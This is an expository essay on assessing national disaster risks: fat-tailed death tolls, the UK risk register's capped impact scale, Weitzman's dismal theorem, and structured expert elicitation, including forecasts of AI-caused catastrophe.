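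The assessors in year 4 would also probably have no new events to learn from, because there is a 99.3% chance that the accident has not happened in the first three years. If they relied on the event record, they might even lower their estimate after three more years without an accident, while the true rate was eight times higher than at the start. They could learn of the increase only from other evidence, such as how many people use the technology, what it can do and how often it nearly fails.

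The length of the assessment period also affects the score. The UK's two-year period for malicious risks means assessors don't have to guess an attacker's capabilities five years ahead, but it leaves out most of the growth. In year 1, the doubling risk scores 2 over two years and 3 over five. The shorter period gives enough warning for measures that officials can put in place within two years, but too little for those that take longer, such as training specialists or replacing vulnerable equipment. Five years is likewise too short for preparations that take a decade.

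Nobody knows that the rate will keep doubling, and it can't do so for long, since a probability of 0.1% would pass 100% after ten doublings. The American flood tests are another reason to be wary of extending trends. Assessors can better justify a projection when they can measure something that drives the risk. If each use of a technology carries the same small chance of disaster, twice as many uses mean twice the risk, and assessors can count uses even when there have been no disasters. But the chance per use may fall as engineers learn, and the link between the measure and the risk has to be causal. Faulkner and Warren point out that flood sizes might correlate with mobile phone ownership, because both have tended to rise over 20 years.

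Growth can affect the score even if assessors aren't confident it will happen. If they think there is a one in five chance that the probability will double every year, and otherwise expect it to stay constant, the overall five-year chance is just over 1%, which scores 3. The possibility of a decline doesn't cancel out the possibility of growth. A probability that halved every year would give a five-year chance of 0.19%, so if doubling and halving were equally likely, the average would be 1.6%, about three times the constant-rate figure.

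## Hazards where a few extreme events do most of the harm

Even with an accurate, up-to-date likelihood, planners know little about a hazard whose harm varies enormously from one event to the next. Many quantities vary much less, such as the heights of adult women, which roughly follow a bell curve. In a bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. About one woman in 44 is more than two standard deviations taller than average (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread), but only about one in 32,000 is more than four, which makes such heights about 700 times rarer.

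A distribution of harm has a fat tail if a few extreme events account for much of the total. The usual model is a power law. Among events that kill at least u people, the chance that the toll exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. Doubling the toll always divides the probability by 2^α, however large the toll already is. If α is 1, an event that kills more than 2 million people is half as likely as one that kills more than 1 million, and the same goes for 20 million and 10 million. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail.

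### The average toll beyond 1,000 deaths

The top impact band on the UK scale covers every disaster with more than 1,000 deaths, so the average toll above that threshold matters. Under a power law, the average toll above a threshold u is u × α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. The table uses u = 1,000.

| Tail exponent | Average toll | Chance that the toll exceeds 10,000 | Share of all deaths from the worst 1% of events |
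|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,500 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 3% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11,000 | 8% | 66% |
| 1 or below | no finite average | 10% or more | not defined |

When the exponent is 1, the death toll has no finite average, because each tenfold range of tolls (1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and so on) adds about 2,300 deaths to the average and there is no largest range. With a smaller exponent, each range adds more than the one before.

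Even when a finite average exists, the average of past events is a poor guide to it. If deaths per disaster follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1 and a true average of 11,000, a record of 72 disasters has an even chance of including none that killed more than about 68,000 people. Disasters above that size account for about two-thirds of the true average, so an analyst whose record lacks them can expect to calculate an average of about 3,800. Occasionally the record includes an extremely large disaster, and the sample average is far too high. Usually it is too low, and the analyst can't tell from the record which case applies.

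### Deaths in epidemics

Epidemics provide the best-known evidence of a fat tail in disaster deaths. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of Covid-19. The average toll is 4.9 million, but the median is 76,000. Three of the 72 (the Black Death, the plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu) account for nearly three-quarters of the deaths.

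One of their tests tracks the largest event's share of the running total. If a distribution has a finite average, that share shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. Almost seven centuries later, the Black Death still accounts for 39% of the total. Taken at face value, this suggests that epidemic deaths have no finite average, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than are alive.

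Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale. If L is the smallest toll in the analysis and H is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020, they replace each toll Y with

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Stretching the tolls this way barely changes any in the record. A toll of 150 million becomes about 151.5 million, but a toll of 7 billion becomes more than 18 billion, and a toll equal to the world population becomes infinite. Because the stretched tolls have no ceiling, standard methods for extreme values apply to them. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the roughly one-third of epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, found a tail exponent of about 0.62, and converted the result back to real deaths. They estimated an average toll of 20.1 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. With smaller epidemics included, the estimate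 was about 7 million, against a raw average of 4.9 million.

They checked the exponent by varying every toll by up to 20% and by deleting up to seven epidemics at random, 10,000 times each, and it always stayed below 1. Varying the tolls by 20% is a rather mild test, since their own sources put the 1918 flu anywhere between 17 and 100 million deaths. The standard error is also large. The usual 95% range for the exponent runs from about 0.4 to about 1.7, and values above 1 would allow a finite average even without the ceiling. The method also relies on a strong form of stationarity, because it assumes that epidemics in ancient Athens and modern cities come from one unchanging distribution.

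Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes that epidemic death tolls follow a power law. He fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve and the average is finite, and it matched all 72 epidemics well. A power law was adequate only for the 21 largest, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent also kept rising as he raised the cut-off, which should not happen with a true power law. He then simulated 72 epidemics from the lognormal distribution, and they gave the same test results that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. With so few events, the largest one's share of total deaths can stay high for a very long time even when the average is finite.

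Corral's criticism weakens the claim about infinity much more than the claim about risk. An epidemic that passes 1 million deaths has about a 30% chance of passing 10 million under Cirillo and Taleb's curve and about a 33% chance under Corral's. The curves differ noticeably only for death tolls larger than any on record. An epidemic that passes 100 million deaths has a 23% chance of passing a billion under Cirillo and Taleb's curve and a 16% chance under Corral's. Corral's curve also implies that the historical average is too low. Even excluding tolls greater than the world population, the curve's average is about 11 million deaths, more than twice the historical average.

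Another reason to expect epidemics to have fat tails is that they grow by multiplying. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that deaths can have no finite average even when an epidemic's growth rate has a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak multiplies its death toll by e^g, where g varies between outbreaks and follows an exponential distribution with an average of m, so that large values quickly become rare. The chance that the toll grows more than x-fold is then x^(−1/m), a power law with an exponent of 1/m, so modest differences in growth produce enormous differences in deaths. Car crashes and falls from ladders don't multiply, so Cirillo and Taleb object when commentators compare the annual tolls of these accidents with those of pandemics. A technological failure that copied itself from system to system might multiply too, but analysts have no record of mass-casualty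 events of that kind to fit a curve to.

Covid-19 shows how quickly one event can change a century's average. Wilson and his co-author write that its official toll makes up 95% of deaths from disasters in the 21st century. That looks slightly high, because they also put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2008 Myanmar cyclone and the 2010 Haiti earthquake at about 200,000 deaths each. With an official Covid-19 toll of about 7 million, those three alone would lower the share to 92%. The official toll is a conservative count, though, and on either figure an average calculated in 2019 would have left out most of the century's disaster deaths so far. Covid-19 killed less than 0.6% of the people it infected, so it was not an especially lethal disease.

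### What one scenario leaves out

Using a single reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out little of the risk from a hazard without a fat tail, but it can leave out most of the risk when the tail is fat. Suppose that death tolls above 1,000 follow a power law with an exponent of 3, and that assessors discard the worst 5% of these events as too unlikely to score. The worst remaining scenario has about 2,700 deaths, and the discarded events account for 14% of expected deaths. With an exponent of 1.1, which gives a much fatter tail, the same rule produces a scenario with about 15,000 deaths, and the discarded events account for 76%.

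The Cabinet Office's pandemic entry gives a toll of about 840,000, which assumes that 2.5% of people with symptoms die. If 10% died, the toll would be nearly 3.4 million. Officials could describe the deadlier pandemic as a variation, but doing so would not change the entry's place on the matrix.

Planners can't prepare for every possible toll, and they don't have to, even when the tail is fat. Cirillo and Taleb give the example of the Dutch sea defences, for which engineers studied the highest sea levels instead of the average ones. Engineers can estimate the level that the sea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding in a year, and that level is finite even when the average doesn't exist. Planners could choose a pandemic scenario in the same way, at a stated probability. The UK scenario has a likelihood band, but, as Hilton pointed out, planners chose the earlier influenza scenario based on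 what the health service could reasonably plan for.

Taleb goes further and advises against basing decisions on any average or point estimate for pandemics unless there is a real reason to think the case is different. Cirillo and Taleb likewise say that planners should never use standard epidemic models for precautionary decisions. That rule is too strict, because a model of how a disease spreads can show whether closing schools or tracing contacts would slow it, which a curve fitted to death tolls can't do.

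### An impact scale that stops at 1,000 deaths

Hilton also criticised the impact scale behind the 2020 register for its open-ended top, set at "1000+" deaths and "£10bn+" of economic damage. He wrote that if the scale had continued in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8. The 2008–09 financial crisis, which happened less than two decades earlier and cost an estimated £1 trillion or more, could reasonably have scored 7.

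The arithmetic supports Hilton. Each band for deaths is about five times as high as the one before, so a score of 6 would start at 5,000 deaths, 7 at 25,000, 8 at 125,000 and 9 at 625,000. Covid-19 had killed just over 100,000 people in the UK when he wrote, which would score 7. The news site The Record later put the toll at more than 200,000, which would score 8. The government's pandemic scenario would score 9.

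The cap remains in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* and *National Risk Register 2025 edition*. The 2026 scale also stops at 5, and its guide describes the top score only as "large numbers of casualties and fatalities, and high economic costs". The lower bands seem unchanged. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a "moderate" risk in the 2026 edition still means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions.

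Range compression is most severe in the top band, which has no upper limit. A disaster with 1,001 deaths and one that killed everyone in the country would get the same impact score, although the second is more than 60,000 times as deadly. In the 2025 matrix, the top band held the pandemic, the larger chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, a failure of the national electricity grid, a civil nuclear accident in the UK, and a radiation release from a nuclear site abroad. Readers can see that the pandemic is more likely than the others, but not whether it is also hundreds of times worse.

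The government also groups some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores, which can hide an extreme scenario too. Suppose one attack in a group would kill 100 people, for an impact of 3, and another would kill 5,000, for an impact of 5. The group would appear at 4, which means 201 to 1,000 deaths, although the two scenarios average 2,550. Averaging scores on a logarithmic scale gives less weight to the largest losses than averaging the losses does.

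The cap matters less if officials use the impact score only to decide which risks need a central government plan, since every risk with a 5 gets one. It matters much more if they use the matrix to decide how much to stockpile or which catastrophe to work on first. Adding more scores would be easy, since at the present rate of increase an 11-point scale would cover the death of everyone in Britain. Few countries have tried to measure the top of the range. Kohler's comparison of nine European assessments, as Wilson and his co-author report it, found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top categories roughly matching the impact of Covid-19, and even those could not separate Covid-19 from a worse pandemic.

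### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If a few extreme outcomes can dominate the total, they might justify almost any sacrifice to avoid them. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman gave this idea its strongest form in 2009, in a paper on catastrophic climate change. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. His "dismal theorem" is that, under certain assumptions, the answer has no upper limit. It rests on these premises:

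- **An extra unit is worth more to poorer people.** At a consumption level C, where today's level is 1, its value is C^(−η), and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much when consumption halves and 100 times as much when it falls by 90%.
- **That value has no maximum.** It keeps rising as consumption approaches zero.
- **Nobody knows how widely future growth could vary.** The logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, but people have to estimate its spread from a limited number of observations.
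- **People start with no firm limit on the spread.** Before looking at the data, they don't rule out very large values.

Uncertainty about the spread turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The expected value of the extra unit of consumption is the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures, where C is consumption. This average is infinite because, as consumption falls towards zero, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks. If η is 2, every tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the value by 100, while the probability shrinks by a smaller factor each time. With a tail exponent of 10, a fall to a thousandth of today's consumption is about 58 times less likely than a fall to a hundredth. The next tenfold fall makes the outcome about 18 times less likely, and the one after that about 9 times.

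The tail in this argument comes from ignorance and doesn't require a record of disasters. More observations make it thinner, but no finite number removes it. The theorem therefore appeals to people worried about an unprecedented catastrophe, because it applies to cases where the record is short.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under very limited conditions. He considered it unrealistic that, under Weitzman's assumptions about welfare, a society would pay unlimited amounts to remove an infinitesimal chance of zero consumption, for example from an asteroid. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the danger became clear. This objection is weaker for sudden disasters, which may leave no time to learn.

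Robert Pindyck of MIT argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to have no maximum. With a maximum, the expected value is finite even if the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Weitzman replied to such criticism that the result then depends on where the analyst sets the maximum. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a collapse in consumption, and η is 2, so halving consumption quadruples the value of an extra unit. If consumption falls to 10% of today's level, a guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth about 1.1 units today. If it falls to 1%, the unit is worth about 11, and if it falls to 0.1%, about 1,000. Nobody has data that could settle how low the floor on consumption should be.

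That reply shows that cost-benefit analysis can be very fragile for extreme risks, but it doesn't justify unlimited sacrifice. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange further objected in 2014 that the theorem concerns the value of the first guaranteed unit of consumption, not the total that a society should spend. Once people have secured 1% of today's consumption in every possible future, the next unit can be worth at most 10,000 times its present value, and its expected value is modest if collapse is unlikely. Real policies also don't guarantee consumption in every future. A laboratory inspection or a stockpile lowers the chance of a disaster or limits the harm, usually by an uncertain amount.

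### From a fat tail to a budget

The pandemic data don't establish the premises of Weitzman's result, which requires a fat tail in the logarithm of consumption. That is a much stronger condition than a fat tail in deaths, which can't exceed the size of the population. The epidemic record does show that a single scenario and a capped score can leave out most of the expected harm, under both Corral's curve and Cirillo and Taleb's.

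A fat tail describes how harm varies once a disaster occurs. It doesn't show that an imagined disaster is possible, or how likely it is. Suppose a technology might kill all 8 billion people on Earth. If the annual probability is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year, and a government willing to spend £2 million to prevent one death could justify up to £16 billion a year for a measure that removed the risk completely. If the probability is one in a billion, it could justify up to £16 million a year. A measure that removed only 1% of the risk would be worth a hundredth as much in each case. There are also many conceivable catastrophes, and a government can't spend its whole budget on each.

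Wilson and his co-author make a more defensible case for spending on extreme risks. They argue that ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is enough to make global catastrophes a priority, even when it counts only people alive today. By their simple estimates, several such risks have a higher expected annual loss than all typical natural hazards combined. Critics can check this claim because it uses finite numbers, but it depends on probabilities that Wilson and his co-author acknowledge are highly uncertain.

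## Structured expert judgement as a source of probabilities

When a hazard has no historical record, estimates of its probability usually rely on opinion, which a government can collect well or badly. Structured expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' probabilities. Analysts fix the method in advance, ask for numbers and record who gave each judgement. They have used it to assess reactor safety, ice sheets, food poisoning and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

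### How an ordinary panel goes wrong

Specialists who estimate the likelihood of a disaster are prone to several common errors. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) lists relying on events that come easily to mind, looking for evidence that supports a first view, trusting one's own judgement too much, and anchoring on irrelevant information, such as the first figure somebody mentions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) mentions group biases and dominating personalities among the drawbacks of bringing the specialists together in a meeting.

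Vague words hide disagreement. Assessors of the Great Barrier Reef mostly rate its condition from "very good" to "very poor", and two of them can agree on "poor" while picturing different reefs. Asking for percentages helps, but people also use percentages loosely. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar surveyed experts about attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Johns Hopkins APL's *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) reports that unusually many of their answers fell between 50% and 59%, perhaps because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they don't know.

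Choosing more eminent experts may not help, because knowing a subject is a different skill from expressing the limits of that knowledge in numbers. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence from many fields that years of experience, self-ratings and peer recommendations don't predict how well someone judges under uncertainty.

### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that tests experts' judgement directly. Experts answer target questions, which officials care about, and seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. Analysts then give more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

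A seed question should come from the experts' own field, but they should not be able to look up or remember the answer. One used at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

The procedure goes as follows:

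1. Analysts write the questions and try them out on one or two specialists, who then can't serve on the panel.
2. Each expert answers alone, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The true value should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, and between the 5th and 95th 90% of the time.
3. Analysts count how many true answers fell into each of the four bins that the percentiles create. A well-calibrated expert should have about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them.
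4. They turn the counts into a calibration score and the narrowness of the expert's ranges into an information score.
5. They multiply the two scores to get a weight, and give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off.
6. They average the experts' distributions for each target question, using the weights.

For M seed questions, the calibration score starts from

T = 2M × Σ s ln(s/p)

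where s is the share of answers in a bin, p is the share expected there, and the sum covers the four bins. T is zero if the shares match perfectly. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, so 1 is the best possible score. The information score is Σ p ln(p/r), where r is the share of the whole possible range that the bin covers. It is zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over everything, and it rises as the ranges narrow.

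Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, all with answers between 0 and 100%. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert repeats the same three figures for every question, including a median of 50. The true answers are 15, 25, 35, 42, 48, 53, 57, 66, 72 and 88.

| Expert | 5th and 95th percentiles | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
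| Ada | 10 and 90 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.037 | 0.020 | 10% |
| Ben | 20 and 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.187 | 90% |
| Cara | 40 and 60 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0 |

Cara's ranges are the most informative, but six of the ten answers fall outside them, and she fails a cut-off of 0.05. Ada is well calibrated, but her ranges are so wide that they give very little information. Ben therefore gets nearly all the weight.

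Suppose the target question is how long the worst failure of a new payment technology in the next five years will last. Ada's distribution implies a 20% chance that it will last more than a week, Ben's implies 3%, and Cara's implies 0.1%. Equal weights give 7.7%, which scores 4 for likelihood on the UK scale. Performance weights give 4.7%, which scores 3.

The example also shows how much can depend on one person. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into moderate differences in calibration. With ten questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83. They describe an expert whose score would fall from 0.83 to 0.39 if four of the expert's medians exactly equalled the true answers, because the procedure counts an exact match as falling in the lower bin. They consider both scores good. But the weights depend on the product of the calibration and information scores, so the four exact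 matches would cut the expert's unnormalised weight by more than half.

The standard version also works only for quantities, such as the length of a failure or a number of deaths, whereas a register needs the probability that an event happens. Cooke proposed a version for such questions, but Hanea and Nane say that few people have applied it and that it needs many more seed questions. Analysts can sometimes avoid this problem, as in the payment example, by asking about a quantity and reading off the chance that it exceeds a threshold.

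### Performance weights against equal weights

Most experts do badly on the seed variables. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies since 2006 in which 530 experts assessed 580 seed variables. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Simply averaging all the experts' assessments is still competitive, because errors in different directions partly cancel.

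In early comparisons, Cooke's method scored higher than equal weighting of experts in 44 of 45 studies. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the test used the method's own scoring formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. This gave Cooke's method an advantage.

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the others. The first attempts gave mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other researchers found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant advantage when they extended the sample to 40. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests were biased because they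 removed one question at a time. Removing a question that an expert got wrong raises that expert's weight in the combined forecast for that question.

Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable to performance weights would be about one in five million.

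Performance weights do better than equal weights because they give narrower ranges, though they lose a little calibration. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Because Cooke scored both methods with his own formula, the most useful check is one that his formula doesn't reward. In an earlier test that Colson and Cooke describe, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions from different splits of the data. Asking for ranges helps even without performance weights. In the ground beef example, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true figure of 200.

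Experts' good scores might also be luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only noise, the original panel's average calibration should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, though Cooke and colleagues still expect the differences to be noise in about a fifth of panels.

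The remaining weakness is that seed questions can share a cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, re-examined a panel on political violence that had answered 21 seed questions. Eight of them asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions. If violence surged everywhere that year, an expert who missed the surge would get many questions wrong through a single mistake. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. All 15 experts with complete answers had calibration scores below 0.001, and the usual procedure gave one of them 98% of the weight. Correcting for the shared cause moved 13% of the weight to two others, but the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

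Calleo's correction makes the scores fairer, but in simulated panels the corrected weights predicted new questions about as well as the uncorrected ones or slightly worse. Weights without a cut-off clearly beat equal weights, while the version that chooses the cut-off with the best score gained little or nothing. So the evidence for using seed questions is good, but the evidence for giving nearly all the weight to one or two people is much weaker.

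### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) focuses more on improving judgements than on ranking the people who make them.

Organisers recruit a varied group. Each member investigates the question alone, then privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. Asking for the lowest and highest values before the best guess reduces overconfidence. The organisers then show everyone the group's estimates, and members discuss the evidence and clear up different readings of the question. Each member gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Members do not have to agree, which *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* presents as an advantage over methods that seek consensus.

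Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish and the number of days above 28°C. They assigned 76 participants at random to eight groups and worked with them remotely. Measured against the actual outcomes, pooled group estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and discussion improved both. Because the reef is monitored frequently, the test covered quantities with recent data, so it can't show that discussion improves estimates of events nobody has seen.

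### The Sheffield framework

Experts using the Sheffield framework finish by agreeing on an answer. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the framework at the University of Sheffield and publish its documents and software as SHELF, so that even an untrained facilitator can run a session. European food safety assessors use the framework regularly.

As *Dietary reference values for sodium* describes the method, experts first write down their own probability distributions in private. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the distributions and the reasons behind them. The group then agrees on a single distribution that represents what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and hearing the discussion, so members don't have to average their views or change their minds. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects* reports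 a session of this kind with seven experts, and the guidance it followed recommends no more than six to eight.

A facilitated discussion gives officials one distribution with a written explanation, and it lets experts combine evidence that no formula could weigh. Dominant experts can still sway the group, though the private first round and the facilitator limit their influence. Without scores on seed questions, an outsider can't easily tell whether the group is well calibrated or merely unanimous.

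### Elicitation in a national assessment

The United States used elicitation for part of its first national assessment, which covered threats and hazards that could test the country's preparedness. The Department of Homeland Security published a summary as *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011). Analysts took the figures for natural and technological hazards largely from historical records. They found no suitable frequency data for cyber attacks, so they asked intelligence officials for estimates. The appendices of a later working draft, *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), describe their method.

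The analysts first separated attacks on data that cost at least $1 billion from attacks on physical infrastructure that killed someone or cost at least $100 million. In July 2011, representatives of six bodies, including the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency, attended a half-day session to agree on definitions and begin estimating. Four of the six bodies then filled in a form. For each type of target, such as the financial system or a dam, they judged whether successful attacks would happen more or less than once a year, then chose a bin. For attacks expected less than once a year, the bins were annual probabilities of 1% or less, 10%, 25% and 50%. The analysts combined the answers into a range and sent the results back for comment.

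The lowest bin, "1% or less", is very coarse. An annual probability of 1% comes to 4.9% over five years, so the bin covers likelihood scores 1, 2 and 3 on the UK scale. An expert who believed the figure was 4% had no obvious bin to choose.

The experts gave frequencies for cyber attacks but couldn't agree on the consequences. The published tables list deaths, injuries and economic losses as "not determined", so nobody could calculate an expected loss. The frequencies are classified, which prevents outsiders from checking them.

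The team had little time because a presidential directive had set the deadline, but it took a more careful approach where it could reuse earlier work. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, analysts had spent two months in 2010 on elicitation. Experts agreed on definitions, studied the material, gave their judgements individually and then reviewed the results together. The cyber procedure had some of these features, but no seed questions appear in its description. The organisers gave participants a list of past incidents to help them think about possible harm, which may have anchored them on the kinds of attack that had already happened. By 2015 the department considered the cyber frequencies out of date because the threat had evolved so much.

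### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Intelligence officials in 2011 at least had records of smaller cyber attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit organisation, asked for the probability of disasters that have never happened. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general, and the other 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. A US intelligence research agency funded the first of those earlier tournaments, and its organisers found the best forecasters by scoring thousands of ordinary citizens on current events. For this reason, Colson and Cooke regard it as support for weighting by performance.

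Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two groups. Finally, they read the arguments of another team. They could update their forecasts throughout. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what others would say and for writing persuasive explanations.

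The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median forecasts for AI by 2100 were as follows.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' figures are about six and eight times as high as the superforecasters'. If the risk were the same every year, the forecasts for a catastrophe would imply a five-year probability of about 0.14% for the superforecasters and 0.8% for the experts. These score 1 and 2 for likelihood on the UK scale. Anyone who expects more of the risk to fall in the early years would give a higher five-year figure.

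Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, who spent about eight weeks studying each other's arguments. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain much of the disagreement. The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years, so part of the dispute was about how fast AI would become powerful and how quickly people would adapt. When the institute looked for questions that events could settle within a few years, it found none that would close more than a small part of the gap.

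Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved, and the institute published the scores in 2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but both badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
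| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the real outcomes about two and a half times as much probability, which counts in their favour. But all four outcomes had the same cause, faster progress in AI than people expected, so the questions are closer to one test than to four, as with the terrorism questions in Calleo's panel. Being wrong about the speed of progress also doesn't settle how dangerous the result will be. The institute found little relation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

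### Surveys, panels and risk models for AI

Surveys give less reliable numbers than tournaments because respondents don't see each other's reasoning or have the question explained. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending a questionnaire to a large list of experts. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. A different set of respondents was asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen. This twofold difference from wording alone is small compared with the gaps in the tournament, but it is enough to move a risk from one likelihood band to another.

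Later panels have answered narrower questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the organisers told them to suppose that AI models could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% when they also supposed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Over five years those figures come to about 1.5%, 7.3% and 2%, which would score 3, 4 and 3 for likelihood in Britain if the epidemic reached it.

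These conditional answers are more useful to an official than a single total, because they show what the experts think each measure would achieve. They go out of date quickly, though. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a test of OpenAI's o3 model suggested that AI had reached it by April 2025, before the institute published the experts' forecasts.

Other researchers ask experts to estimate the parts of a model instead of judging the whole risk at once. In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. SaferAI asked human experts for some of these figures, used language models as simulated experts for others, and linked both to AI systems' scores on hacking tests.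 This gives critics specific numbers to dispute. But like fault trees, the models omit any attack that nobody thought of, and a simulated expert may overlook the same things as the people whose writing trained it.

### Does calibration carry over?

Cooke's method (the classical model) and superforecasting both assume that people who judge well on questions whose answers can be checked will also judge well on questions whose answers can't. Hanea and Nane call this one of the main assumptions of the classical model.

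The case for scoring experts on seed questions is that calibration seems to be partly a lasting skill. Performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, and shuffling the answers among experts shows that the differences between them are too large to be noise. Some of the errors the questions expose, such as giving ranges that are far too narrow, are habits that experts probably keep when the subject becomes harder. An official who has to rely on an expert therefore has better reason to trust one who scored well than one who scored badly.

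One objection to structured expert judgement is that researchers can rarely check the answers to the target questions. Colson and Cooke note that experts are consulted because observations are scarce, so nearly all the evidence compares performance on one set of answerable questions with performance on another. Skill doesn't always transfer even between answerable tasks. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the relationships between them. They add that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. An AI catastrophe is much further from any available seed question than one shellfish disease is from another.

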